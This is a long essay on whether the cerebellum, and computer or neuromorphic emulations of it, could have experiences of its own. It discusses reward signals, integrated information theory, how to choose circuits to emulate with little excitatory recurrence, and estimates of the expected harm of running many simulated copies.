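That leaves the brainstem, the cerebellum and other structures beneath the cortex. Merker credits the upper brainstem, the site of the proposed bottleneck, and experiments on cats support this over the cerebellum. Coppola reports that cats can still show the full range of angry behaviour after losing everything in front of the hypothalamus, but not after a cut further back, through the brainstem. Such a cut normally leaves the cerebellum in place, so the cerebellum evidently can't organise the behaviour without the structures in front of the cut. In people,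 damage to the upper brainstem can cause a coma even when scans show no damage to the cortex or cerebellum.

The children's behaviour is therefore poor evidence for experience in the cerebellum, though no observation of behaviour could rule out an experience that has no effect on behaviour.

### Split-brain patients

Split-brain patients are the best evidence that a brain can contain an experience the person can't report. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two cerebral hemispheres. If an experimenter then briefly shows a picture on the patient's left, the signal reaches only the right hemisphere. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, so the patient may say that they saw nothing while their left hand picks out the matching object.

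Some researchers conclude that split-brain patients have two separate streams of experience. Others think each patient is still a single subject, but one in whom information no longer flows freely. Muehlhauser leaves open whether each hemisphere is a separate moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally.

The right hemisphere is a plausible second subject because it closely resembles the left hemisphere, which can describe its experiences, and because it controls a hand that can answer new questions. Neither is true of the cerebellum. A learned blink shows that the cerebellum can respond to a tone, but a simple electronic circuit could do that too. Fischer and colleagues imagine a technology that would let parts of the brain report their own states. This might not help with the cerebellum, which could conceivably have experiences without being able to form any judgement about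 them.

Evidence from split-brain patients makes separate experience harder to dismiss in principle, but not much more likely in the cerebellum. The earlier illustrative credence of about 80% in step 4 still seems reasonable. It depends mostly on how far one trusts functionalism and the theories in the previous section, so someone could reasonably defend 60% or 95% from the same evidence.

### Reward signals in the cerebellum

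A separate experience in the cerebellum would matter much less if it had no valence, and Fischer and colleagues note that some conscious states may have none. Experiments over the past decade have shown that the cerebellum's granule cells carry information about reward as well as about the senses and movement. The cerebellum therefore looks like a weaker candidate for neutral experience than it did when only the sensory and movement signals were known.

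In *Cerebellar granule cells encode the expectation of reward*, Wagner, Kim and colleagues (2017) trained mice to push a handle for sugar water that arrived after a short delay. They recorded the activity of 561 granule cells in six mice and occasionally withheld the water. About 5.5% of the cells responded mainly to the reward, 12.3% became active when the reward failed to arrive, and 8.9% were active while the mouse waited for it. The last group stayed active longer if no water came. In a second task, a tone normally preceded the water, and these cells were not active when water arrived without the tone.

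Mice lick as they wait and drink, so some of this activity might reflect licking. Wagner and colleagues compared trials with more and less licking and concluded that it did not explain the results, but according to a later review, *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*, they had not completely separated the activity from licking. Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, avoided the problem by delivering a dopamine reward directly into the brain, so the mice had nothing to drink. Many granule cells still became active before the reward and stopped when it came. The duration of their activity also matched the wait, whether it was one second or two.

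Climbing fibres also carry reward signals. In *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation* (2024), 55% of the climbing fibres recorded in mice fired when a reward arrived. In monkeys, however, Larry, Yarkoni and colleagues (2019), in *Cerebellar climbing fibers encode expected reward size*, found that climbing fibres became more active when a cue indicated a large reward, but that the size of the reward made no difference when the monkey received it. If this activity were pleasure, one would expect more of it when the larger reward came. It is easier to interpret as a teaching signal, which is how Heffley and Hull (2019), in *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers*, explain similar activity in mice.

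*The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing* (2025) reports that the human cerebellum helps process reward, but differently from the striatum, one of the brain's main reward structures. It also reports that people find it rewarding to be right even about a bad outcome, so a signal about whether a prediction was correct need not reflect whether the outcome was pleasant.

### What the cerebellum sends to the reward system

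The cerebellum can also influence reward elsewhere in the brain. In *Cerebellar Modulation of the Reward Circuitry and social behavior* (2019), Carta, Chen and colleagues studied fibres that run from the cerebellar nuclei of mice to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine cells. They made the fibres sensitive to light and switched on the light whenever a mouse entered one quarter of a box. The mice spent more than 70% of their time there, and found the stimulation as rewarding as direct stimulation of the dopamine cells. Mice also needed normal activity in these fibres to prefer another mouse to an empty cage. But The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that switching the fibres on did not change how the mice interacted.

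It is unclear how important this pathway normally is. According to *Recent Advances in the Understanding of Specific Efferent Pathways*, the connection appears to be small, and some researchers have failed to find it. The pathway may also have unpleasant effects, as *Cerebellar control of fear learning via the cerebellar nuclei* (2023) describes experiments that link it to depression-like behaviour in stressed mice.

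Carta's mice probably felt something pleasant, but this doesn't mean their cerebellum felt it. The light made cells in the midbrain fire, and those cells send dopamine to much of the brain, so the cerebellum may have only influenced the experience.

### Would the experience be pleasant or unpleasant?

The most suggestive result comes from a further experiment by Filio and colleagues, in which untrained mice learned to make a modest number of pushes when their only "reward" was stimulation of their climbing fibres. Activity arriving in the cerebellum had led the mice to repeat an action, which is one of the effects of pleasure. But the cerebellum might have produced this effect by exciting the midbrain's dopamine cells, and a signal can strengthen a habit without being felt.

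Reward signals therefore hardly change the chance that the cerebellum has experiences. They do make it more likely that any experiences it has are pleasant or unpleasant, because a system with no information about good and bad outcomes would have little to base such feelings on. If there is a 20% chance that the cerebellum has experiences, and a one-in-three chance that any experiences it has are pleasant or unpleasant, the chance that it has pleasant or unpleasant experiences is about 7%. The 20% and the one-in-three are both rough guesses, and there is even less evidence for the one-in-three.

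Nobody could tell from these signals whether such an experience was good or bad overall. Wagner and colleagues found more cells that responded to missing rewards than to rewards, but a system that learns from its errors would need many such cells whether or not it felt disappointment. The person's own mood might not be a reliable guide either. Fischer and colleagues point out that if the feelings of a brain part don't affect the animal's behaviour, natural selection can't keep them similar to the animal's own. Someone could then enjoy a meal while their cerebellum suffered.

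## Whether the conclusion carries over to a simulated circuit

Researchers have already run a computer model with about as many neurons as a human cerebellum, so step 5 applies to current work. However, the models built so far differ from the real cerebellum in ways that matter to the argument.

### What researchers have simulated

*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model with 68.6 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The model ran on all 82,944 nodes of the K computer, Japan's flagship supercomputer until 2019. Each node simulated one square millimetre of the cerebellar sheet, including 819,200 granule cells and 1,024 Purkinje cells. One second of cerebellar activity took 578 seconds to compute.

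The task was the optokinetic response, a simple reflex in which the eyes follow a slowly moving scene to keep the image steady. The team represented the scene as a smoothly rising and falling current, which they fed into the cells that supply the granule cells. The Purkinje cells fired more as the input fell and less as it rose, within the range that other researchers have recorded in animals. The output cells showed the opposite pattern to the Purkinje cells, as expected, but the model did not include eyes for them to control.

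Each model neuron was a single point with no branching dendrites. It added up its inputs and fired when its voltage crossed a threshold. The synapses had fixed strengths, so the model couldn't learn. The team also left out the error signal that climbing fibres carry when the image slips across the retina.

The wiring was simplified too. Software chose the connections at random, following rules about how far each type of cell reaches. At this density, the model had about 85 million Purkinje cells, over five times the human number, and the connection rules gave each of them only a few thousand parallel-fibre inputs instead of 100,000 or more. None of the connections listed for the model start in the cerebellar nuclei, so the model lacked their reinforcing feedback to the granule cells. The Golgi cells' damping loop was present, but at rest these cells fired only once every ten seconds, compared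 with 2 to 25 times a second in rodents. Koch's phrase "almost entirely feedforward" fits this model better than the cerebellum.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal dynamics. By that standard, this is a simulation. Even a minimal emulation needs an accurate map of the synapses, and nobody has one for a human cerebellum. The largest piece of human brain mapped in that detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues regard human-scale simulations as tests of feasibility.

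Smaller models have run as fast as a real cerebellum. *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (Gosui and Yamazaki, 2016) describes one with over a million neurons, which ran on four graphics processors. Its speed made it practical to simulate five days of learning in the same eye reflex. Yamaura and colleagues also mention a model with a billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's cerebellum, that ran in real time on another supercomputer.

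The cerebellum is unusually easy to simulate at this scale because its wiring is local. The software on the K computer divides a circuit into tiles that exchange signals only with their neighbours, which works well when there are few long-range connections. Step 3 of the five-step argument also relies on this scarcity, so the circuits that would lack consciousness under that argument are among the easiest to build in large numbers.

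### If organisation is what matters

When a granule cell fires, it makes certain Purkinje cells more likely to fire. In an emulation, a number representing the granule cell changes the numbers representing those Purkinje cells. Chandaria and colleagues describe the functionalist view that whether software is conscious depends on whether it perfectly reproduces the computation and causal organisation of a conscious system. On this view, it makes no difference whether cells or transistors carry out the computation, or whether the software runs directly on a machine or inside another program.

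The same reasoning supports step 5. If the original cerebellum lacks experience because of its organisation, a faithful copy of that organisation lacks it too.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a related principle of analogy, under which people should decide how to treat an emulated animal by comparing it with a real one. Sandberg told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives the example that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg does not expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, and suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers to be safe.

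The principle gives less reassurance about the cerebellum than step 5 needs. Sandberg wants to stop researchers from treating an emulated mouse worse than a real one just because it is software. Step 5 uses the comparison in the opposite direction, to conclude that a copy has no more experience than its original. That requires the functionalist claim itself, not just a policy of caution. Any doubt about the original also carries over to the copy. If organisation is all that matters, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the living cerebellum has its own experience should give a perfect emulation about the same chance.

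Whether a simulation is "perfect" depends on how much detail has to match. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) cites an earlier roadmap that listed eleven possible levels of detail, from individual molecules to single equations for whole populations of neurons. More detail makes a model more accurate but requires more data and computing power. Linssen and Koene propose testing emulations on their behaviour and skills. Such tests could show that an emulated cerebellum times a blink correctly, but not whether it captures whatever makes the difference to experience.

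Most omissions probably make experience less likely, because a model without gap junctions, electric fields or chemical spillover has fewer interactions between its cells than the tissue has. Changes that add something are the greater risk to the conclusion. For instance, someone might simplify a model by replacing an inhibitory cell with a direct connection between granule cells. If that connection were excitatory, it could create the kind of loop that the real cerebellum lacks. The model on the K computer contains no such connection.

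### If the hardware is what matters

Tononi and Koch reject the functionalist answer even for a simulation that includes the biophysics of every synapse. A computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the machine, and they think a simulated brain likewise doesn't have the brain's consciousness. In their view, consciousness depends on the effects that physical parts have on one another, and in a computer those parts are transistors.

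To assess a simulated cerebellum, one would therefore have to calculate Φ for the computer running it. Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer would break down into many tiny complexes, each with a low Φ, because each transistor connects directly to only a few others. They also think the computer's parts would have their strongest effects on one another at the speed of its clock, far faster than the events it simulates.

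They add a comparison with a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a moving head that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Given enough time and tape, it could run any program, including a simulated brain. But all its causal power would lie in the head, which follows one of a few instructions at a time. Most of the simulated brain would be marks on the tape, inactive until the head reached them.

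This argument does not depend on which program the computer runs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends the theory, predicts that the computer will break down into parts whatever its software. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) draws the same implication even for a perfect simulation of a human brain.

Besides the cerebellar model, the K computer ran a model of the cerebral cortex with 6 billion neurons, about a third of the number in the human cortex, and 24.5 trillion synapses. A functionalist would have more reason to suspect that the cortical model was conscious, because cortical wiring has the excitatory loops and long-range connections that many theories require. On Tononi and Koch's view, both models were the same machine doing arithmetic, so their theory, which did the most to make the cerebellum a famous example, gives no reason to think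 one model more likely to be conscious than the other on this kind of hardware.

Someone unsure which view is right can still prefer the cerebellum to the cortex, but less strongly. Suppose they give a 30% chance to the view that only hardware matters and an ordinary computer feels nothing, and a 70% chance to the view that the simulated organisation matters. If the organisation matters, they think a simulated cerebellum has an 80% chance of lacking experience and a simulated patch of cortex has a 50% chance. Their overall probabilities of no experience are then 86% for the cerebellum and 65% for the cortex. Allowing for the hardware view makes both look safer and narrows the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 21.

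It would be unwise to give the hardware view much more weight than that when deciding what to build. The prediction about computers is a suspicion rather than a calculated result, and it depends on a disputed theory. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) looks for AI designs with as little potential for consciousness as possible. Hoel accepts that networks run as computer programs are unconscious according to the theory, but argues that one theory's conclusion is not enough.

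Integrated information theory doesn't rule out consciousness in all digital hardware. Tononi accepts that a large enough physical grid of XOR gates would be conscious. A specialised chip in which many gates continually updated their neighbours might therefore have a high Φ while running a harmless program. Anyone who relied on the theory would have to inspect the chip itself, because they couldn't learn anything about it from the cerebellum's wiring.

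### Neuromorphic chips

The simulated wiring matters again if the hardware has the same layout. Neuromorphic chips contain physical components that act as neurons and synapses. In 1991, Mahowald and Douglas presented an early example that responded to an input current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex, using an analogue circuit. Tononi and Koch see no reason why models of the brain built directly in hardware could not one day approach a human level of consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* likewise accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as people.

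Under integrated information theory, a neuromorphic cerebellum could then differ from a neuromorphic cortex for the same reasons the living structures do. If the cerebellum's weakly interacting modules keep its Φ low, chips with the same physical connections should also have low Φ. Nobody has calculated Φ for real cerebellar wiring, however, so this would be a reason to prefer the cerebellum over the cortex but would not guarantee that the chips lack consciousness.

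Calling a chip "neuromorphic" doesn't settle whether it copies the brain's causal structure. *Duplicating the Brain* argues that the intuitive idea of building a physical brain is too vague to show which of these chips could duplicate one. SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, is often called neuromorphic, but it simulates its neurons in software on about a million small digital processors. Tononi and Koch would presumably count it as an ordinary computer. An analogue chip with a separate component for each neuron is a different case, even if it produces the same spikes.

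### Running a circuit on its own

An emulated cerebellum would also differ from a living one because it would run without the rest of the brain, and part of that difference is in its input. Granule cells in the K computer model could fire only when other cells excited them, so nearly all of the model's neurons would have stayed silent without input. The Purkinje cells received a constant current that stood in for their natural spontaneous firing.

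The team therefore had to invent an input. In one test, the cells that supply the granule cells fired steadily at 50 spikes a second. The granule cells responded in bursts at irregular intervals, different cells at different times, and the set of active cells changed gradually over two seconds. Yamaura and colleagues attribute this to the loop between granule cells and Golgi cells. An isolated circuit can evidently produce varied activity from an input that carries almost no information, so varied activity alone is poor evidence that the circuit is doing anything meaningful.

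Artificial input can also remove a possible source of valence. Unlike the reward signals in mouse granule cells, a wave of current that represents a moving scene carries no information about good or bad outcomes. This is less reassuring if the builders add learning, which needs an error signal, or feed in recordings from an animal that is hungry or in pain.

Isolating the cerebellum also cuts the excitatory loops that run from the cerebellar nuclei through the thalamus and the red nucleus. On theories that require excitatory recurrence, an isolated cerebellum is therefore a weaker candidate for experience than one connected to the rest of the brain.

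According to integrated information theory, complexes can't overlap, so a group of cells cut out of a larger complex may become a complex of its own. Tononi and Koch similarly predict that if the fibres joining the two cerebral hemispheres gradually weakened, one mind would at some point suddenly become two. On neuromorphic hardware, isolating part of a circuit could likewise create a new subject. The risk seems greater for pieces of cortex, but the cerebellar nuclei might also belong to the brain's main complex, so even a part of the cerebellum could become a separate complex when it runs alone.

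For a faithful emulation of the whole cerebellum, run alone on an ordinary computer, the 80% used earlier for illustration still looks too low for step 5. If step 4 is right, about 90% seems reasonable, because functionalism and integrated information theory lead to the same conclusion for different reasons, and isolation removes more of the relevant loops than it adds. The remaining doubt is mostly about errors in the model and unexpected effects of isolation.

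Builders could try to avoid those effects by replaying real input. Suppose they recorded every signal that entered a person's cerebellum for a minute and fed the recording into a perfect emulation. Its cells would fire just as the originals had. But the person's cerebellum affected what the cortex and the eyes did next, and so changed its own later input. The emulation's output would change nothing, because the recording already fixed all the input. A functionalist who thinks mental states depend on their effects on behaviour could deny that the two systems share those states, even though every spike was the same.

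Connecting the emulation to a body would close some of these loops, as researchers have begun to do with simpler models. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* connects a small cerebellar model, with 88,158 granule cells and 69 Purkinje cells, to models of the cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, which help select movements. Together they control a simulated mouse body, and the cerebellar part adjusts how much to amplify the motor commands. Yamaura and colleagues also plan to connect their cerebellar model to a simulated cortex and thalamus. Step 5 would apply only to the cerebellar part of such a system, since the rest models the structures that most theorists consider conscious.

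## Using these features to choose which circuits to emulate

The five-step argument suggests that when emulating any of several circuits would answer the same scientific question, researchers should choose one that is feedforward and modular, with little excitatory recurrence. This rule is an inference from the evidence about the cerebellum, not an established method, and nobody appears to have proposed it in print for emulated circuits.

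The closest published proposal to this one concerns brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) suggests that researchers who plan to use an organoid that might be sentient, meaning capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences, should have to consider whether one without any brainstem structures would do instead. This is also a way of choosing a safer circuit, but it depends on which part of the brain is present rather than on how the cells are connected.

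To apply the rule for emulated circuits, researchers need a measure of excitatory recurrence. They can leave out the inhibitory cells and make a table of how many extra spikes one spike in each remaining cell causes in each of the others. The table's largest eigenvalue, ρ (rho), is the factor by which circulating activity eventually grows or shrinks at each step. If two cells each cause half a spike in the other, ρ is 0.5. A circuit without excitatory loops has a ρ of zero, however many connections it has. This measure leaves out loops that reinforce activity through two inhibitory links, such as the one from the cerebellar nuclei to the granule cells, so researchers would have to list those separately.

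### Four test cases

A patch of cerebellar cortex a few millimetres across passes easily when run alone. Its granule cells don't excite one another, and any unipolar brush cells probably form chains, so ρ is zero.

The whole cerebellum, also running alone, passes with a reservation, because it includes the reinforcing feedback from the nuclei to the granule cells.

A small cortical circuit of, say, 10,000 neurons fails the rule, since most of its cells excite their neighbours. But this is only weak evidence that it feels anything, because the circuit is too small to broadcast information across a brain and probably doesn't monitor its own states. Birch notes that neuroscientists have worked with small samples of cortical tissue for years without anyone suggesting that the samples might be sentient. The rule gives a reason to prefer the cerebellar patch, but not to avoid the cortical circuit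 altogether.

A cerebellum coupled to a large emulated cortex fails these criteria by a wide margin, mostly because of the cortex. Researchers have built much simpler systems of this kind. *Cortico-cerebellar networks as decoupling neural interfaces* (2021) describes a cerebellum-like network that receives a recurrent network's activity and the associated feedback signals, and learns to make predictions from them. The paper argues that the cerebellum could do the same for almost any area of the brain.

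Connecting two circuits can also create a risk that neither has alone. Suppose a patch of cortex returns 70% of its activity to itself on each pass, so that it multiplies an input by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. If a path through the cerebellar nuclei and the thalamus returns another 20%, the total is 90% and the multiplier rises to 10, so a fairly weak connection has tripled the response. Something similar can happen under integrated information theory. *An information integration theory of consciousness* describes simulations in which reciprocal connections can join several small complexes into a large one with a high Φ. Two circuits that each pass the rule could therefore fail it once connected.

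The table shows what each theory implies for the four circuits, assuming that an emulation can have experiences. The entries for integrated information theory also assume that the hardware has the same physical connections as the circuit.

| Theory | Cerebellar patch | Whole cerebellum | Small cortical circuit | Cerebellum with a large cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Tiny subjects at most | More tiny subjects; nuclei uncertain | One subject, probably with a low Φ | A large subject, mainly in the cortex |
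| Recurrent processing | Experience unlikely | Unlikely, despite feedback to the input layer | Possible | Likely |
| Local excitatory feedback | No experience | No experience | Possible, if it has learned to recognise its own output | Likely |
| Global workspace | No experience | No experience | No experience | Likely, if the cortex can broadcast |
| Higher-order | No experience | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if the cortex monitors its own states |
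| Feeling in the brainstem | No experience | No experience | No experience | No experience |

The important change comes between the whole cerebellum and the small cortical circuit for theories based on local recurrence, but only with the large cortex for workspace and higher-order theories. The last row is the same for all four circuits because none of them includes the upper brainstem, so these cases can't test the rule against the view that feeling begins there.

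### The brainstem problem

In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi argues that the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that regulate variables such as blood pressure have no experience because, like the cerebellum, they are modular. But Merker and Solms think feeling originates in deep structures of this kind. If they are right, a researcher who relied on wiring alone could reject a harmless piece of cortex and choose one of the circuits most likely to suffer.

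The two views don't directly contradict each other. A circuit that keeps blood pressure steady may have little to do with the bottleneck Merker describes, and a place where the whole brain's activity comes together is unlikely to be modular. A faithful emulation of the entire upper brainstem might well fail to meet the rule.

Smaller pieces are more worrying. Suppose a team studying obesity emulates a few thousand hypothalamic cells that signal hunger, most of them inhibitory. The circuit's ρ could be close to zero, so it would pass as easily as a cerebellar patch, even though its function is to register that the body lacks something it needs.

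Stimulating deep structures can produce strong emotions, but researchers who locate experience in the cortex reply that the feelings could arise from later activity there. If so, an isolated hunger circuit would feel nothing. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who leans towards this view, told Scientific American, though, that it wouldn't be terribly surprising if deep structures alone could support some basic forms of consciousness.

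The same article describes a plan based on similar reasoning. At least one biotech start-up reportedly hopes to grow human clones without a cerebral cortex, so that they would not be conscious and could be used as replacement bodies. If Merker and Solms are right, leaving out the cortex would not prevent the clones from suffering, just as choosing a circuit without excitatory loops might not prevent an emulation from suffering.

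Birch describes a range of views about which brain mechanisms sentience requires, and argues that each has enough evidence behind it to matter in practical decisions, though none is established. On the narrowest view, sentience requires mechanisms found only in primates. On others, it requires the mammalian cortex, or something in other animals that does the same job. On the broadest views, mechanisms in the midbrain are enough, either in vertebrates alone or also in animals such as insects that have structures with similar functions.

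Birch excludes theories that place sentience in the cerebellum, partly because of a woman born without a cerebellum, described by Yu and colleagues. Her case is weaker evidence than Birch suggests, since it can't rule out that a cerebellum has experiences separate from the person's. But Birch doesn't need certainty to choose which circuits to emulate. Nobody has produced positive evidence that the cerebellum has feelings, whereas the behaviour of children born without a cortex is at least some evidence that the midbrain does.

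Birch derives a "brainstem rule" from this. An organoid of any size is a "sentience candidate" if it develops or connects to a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. A sentience candidate is something whose sentience is a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and about which enough is known to identify risks and design precautions.

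It seems reasonable to extend the brainstem rule to emulations, at least for functionalists. The extended rule would apply to an emulated brainstem that passed the wiring rule, but not to the hunger circuit, which doesn't regulate arousal. Birch offers the brainstem rule as one sufficient reason for precautions and allows for others.

### A stricter rule

A safer approach would be to emulate a circuit only if several kinds of theory imply that it lacks experience, and to check separately for anything that could make an experience pleasant or unpleasant.

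It would be better to group theories of consciousness by the feature they emphasize (physical causal structure, local recurrence, broadcast or self-monitoring, or feeling in the brainstem) than to count them individually. Many theories rely heavily on research into human vision and focus on the cortex, so if workspace, higher-order and recurrent processing theories all imply that the hunger circuit is unconscious, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent theories. A circuit would count as low-risk only if every group of theories implied that it was probably unconscious.

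We can't expect every theory to agree that a given circuit lacks consciousness. In its full form, integrated information theory attributes some consciousness to any causally integrated system, which Birch says would include a kidney organoid or its parts. Birch considers this too speculative to guide policy. One could instead give the theory some weight, but Birch also points out that its supporters have not offered a theory of valence. A circuit with a tiny Φ might then have some experience, but the theory would give no particular reason to think it suffers.

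The check for valence has to be separate because a system can lack the features that many theories associate with consciousness and still be built around needs. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes such software. Its controller tracks unmet needs, assigns positive or negative values to situations, and retrieves the values it stored in similar past situations. It uses all this to choose between broad policies such as approaching and fleeing.

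Borotschnig designed the controller to satisfy four constraints drawn from several theories:

1. No shared workspace makes the system's internal content available for different parts to use as they need.
2. The system doesn't represent its own internal states.
3. It doesn't combine past episodes into an ongoing account of itself.
4. Learning stays within each module.

These constraints are probably the closest thing to a published design rule for avoiding consciousness in software. They are more precise than a general preference for feedforward wiring. For example, the ban on a shared workspace still allows one part to send another a signal with a fixed meaning. Borotschnig doesn't claim that meeting the constraints guarantees a system is unconscious, or that violating them guarantees it is conscious.

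The controller would worry Solms, because it does much the same job that Solms thinks feelings evolved to do. As with the hunger circuit, most theories give little reason for concern about it, but a brainstem theory gives some. Borotschnig's constraints would therefore work better combined with a check for valence.

Builders could check whether a circuit receives signals about needs, rewards or damage, whether it weighs these signals against one another, and whether the result steers its actions or learning. The cerebellum receives reward signals but isn't known to weigh one need against another. A team studying timing could lower the risk by emulating a region that controls eye movements and giving it input with no information about reward, much as Yamaura and colleagues did.

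The check will also flag many harmless systems. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target, and much ordinary software learns from rewards. If a circuit fails the check, researchers should therefore look more closely, and stop only if at least one serious theory also gives them reason to think the circuit has experiences.

### Weighing theories against each other

Researchers could give each theory a weight instead of requiring agreement. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 "stances" on consciousness, which include scientific theories and looser views, such as that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. Under each stance, some of 20 general features, such as self-modelling or intelligence, count as evidence of consciousness. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 more specific properties,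 and the model uses these estimates to infer how likely the system is to have the general features. The model then calculates a probability of consciousness under each stance and averages the results, weighted by how plausible experts find each stance.

The evidence counted against consciousness in 2024 language models, but not decisively. It counted much more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly in favour of consciousness in chickens. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities.

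Averaging can give a minority view a large influence. Suppose someone puts 70% of the weight on theories that give the hunger circuit a 1% chance of having experiences, and 30% on theories that give it a 40% chance. The average is 12.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the theories with less weight. Using only the theories with more weight would give 1%.

Some of the model's indicators don't suit an isolated circuit, such as how well a system solves visual puzzles, which a piece of brain with no eyes can't attempt. Even in people, a failure to respond can be mistaken for a lack of consciousness. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord, and later reported having been frightened and in pain during that time. For a circuit that never had any means of responding, researchers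 should use indicators that concern its internal organisation rather than behavioural ones.

Butlin and colleagues earlier listed indicators of consciousness to look for in AI systems. Chandaria and colleagues point out that this method assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Their own model also gives weight to theories that require a particular physical causal structure, a living body or interaction with an environment. It weights evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation more heavily than evidence about its behaviour, which makes it easier to apply to emulated circuits because their builders know the wiring.

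The results depend heavily on the weights. Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative estimates for current language models range from below 1% to about 80%. Uncertainty that large would make any single figure for a cerebellar patch nearly useless, but researchers need only a ranking to choose between circuits. If the patch scored lower than a small cortical circuit under every reasonable set of weights, they could choose the patch without settling on a theory. The hunger circuit's rank would change with the weight given to brainstem theories, so it needs closer study before anyone treats it as the safer option.

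In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) avoids precise probabilities by asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an "investigation priority" or neither. An investigation priority does not qualify as a candidate, but further research could plausibly change that, and people already treat it in ways that might then call for precautions.

On present evidence, an emulated cerebellar patch, or a whole cerebellum emulated alone, is probably neither a sentience candidate nor an investigation priority. The hunger circuit looks like an investigation priority. An emulated brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles should count as a sentience candidate. The small cortical circuit is harder to classify, and it would become more worrying as researchers enlarged it or connected it to a model of the thalamus.

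### Probability and running time

Even a good ranking of circuits doesn't determine which project risks more suffering, because that also depends on how much the researchers run each one. A simple estimate is

expected harm = *p* × *s* × *n* × *t*

where *p* is the probability that the circuit has unpleasant experiences, *s* is how bad they would be, *n* is the number of copies and *t* is the number of simulated hours each copy runs. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the experiences would be equally bad in both circuits.

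| Project | Probability | Copies | Hours per copy | Expected hours of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellar circuit | 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Small cortical circuit | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The cortical circuit is 20 times as likely to suffer, but the cerebellar project has 5,000 times the expected harm. With these probabilities, the cerebellar project has the greater expected harm whenever its total running time is more than 20 times that of the cortical project. It is quite plausible that the cerebellar circuit would be run many times, since it is easy to simulate and people may see no need to limit a circuit they consider safe.

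The relevant time is simulated time. The model on the K computer produced about six seconds of cerebellar activity per hour of computing. A model that ran ten times faster than a real brain would produce ten hours of activity in that hour. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Chandaria and colleagues cite, warns that copying simulations and running them fast could together lead to an explosion of artificial suffering.

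An expected total of 1,000 hours also does not show how the risk is distributed. All the copies have the same organisation, so probably either all of them suffer or none do. In that case, there is a 99% chance of no suffering and a 1% chance of 100,000 hours of it. Someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would consider this worse than 1,000 hours of suffering for certain.

Counting subjects is also difficult. If each microzone had its own experience, a single copy of the cerebellum could contain thousands of subjects. But some people may doubt that a thousand identical runs contain a thousand times as much suffering as one.

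The alternative to an emulation may be an experiment on animals. Birch warns that too much caution about potentially sentient organoids could lead researchers to keep using animals that are clearly sentient, and the same warning applies to emulations. If the cerebellar project replaced an experiment in which 30 mice each spent 50 hours in distress, it would prevent 1,500 hours of nearly certain suffering and cause an expected 1,000 hours.

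That comparison leaves out the animals used to build the emulation. As Sandberg pointed out in a talk reported by Gizmodo, simulations can't replace animal tests until they are accurate, and making them accurate will probably require animal tests. If building the emulation took 20 mice, also with 50 hours of distress each, the total would rise to 2,000 hours and the emulation would no longer reduce distress. It could still reduce distress if many teams shared the data instead of repeating the experiments.

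### Practical measures

The simplest precaution is to keep a record of the feedback in a model. Builders could calculate ρ and list the reinforcing loops before the first run, then repeat this whenever they changed the connections, replaced inhibitory cells with a shortcut or trained the model. They should include connections made by the surrounding software, because a program that reads a circuit's activity and uses it to adjust the circuit's input creates a loop that won't appear on any map of the synapses. Borotschnig recommends that a system's reports on its own internal states never feed back into its decisions, memory or learning.

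Builders could also evade the wiring rule by unrolling a recurrent circuit into a feedforward one with the same output. The unrolled circuit would have a ρ of zero, but theorists disagree about whether it would lack experience. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch warns that designers may game any published criteria, or that AI systems may learn to. Researchers should therefore assess the original circuit as well as the unrolled version, and give little credit for changes that mainly improve the score.

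A limit on running time would address the risk from large numbers of copies. A project could have a budget of simulated hours, smaller for circuits that rank worse, and need new approval to exceed it. Hours spent on failed versions should count toward the budget. Teams often have to try many settings before a model matches its recordings, and Carboncopies, a group that promotes whole-brain emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems. Failed versions also matter because an error might add excitatory feedback that the original tissue lacks. Software could stop a run if activity lasted much longer after the input ended than it does in the original circuit.

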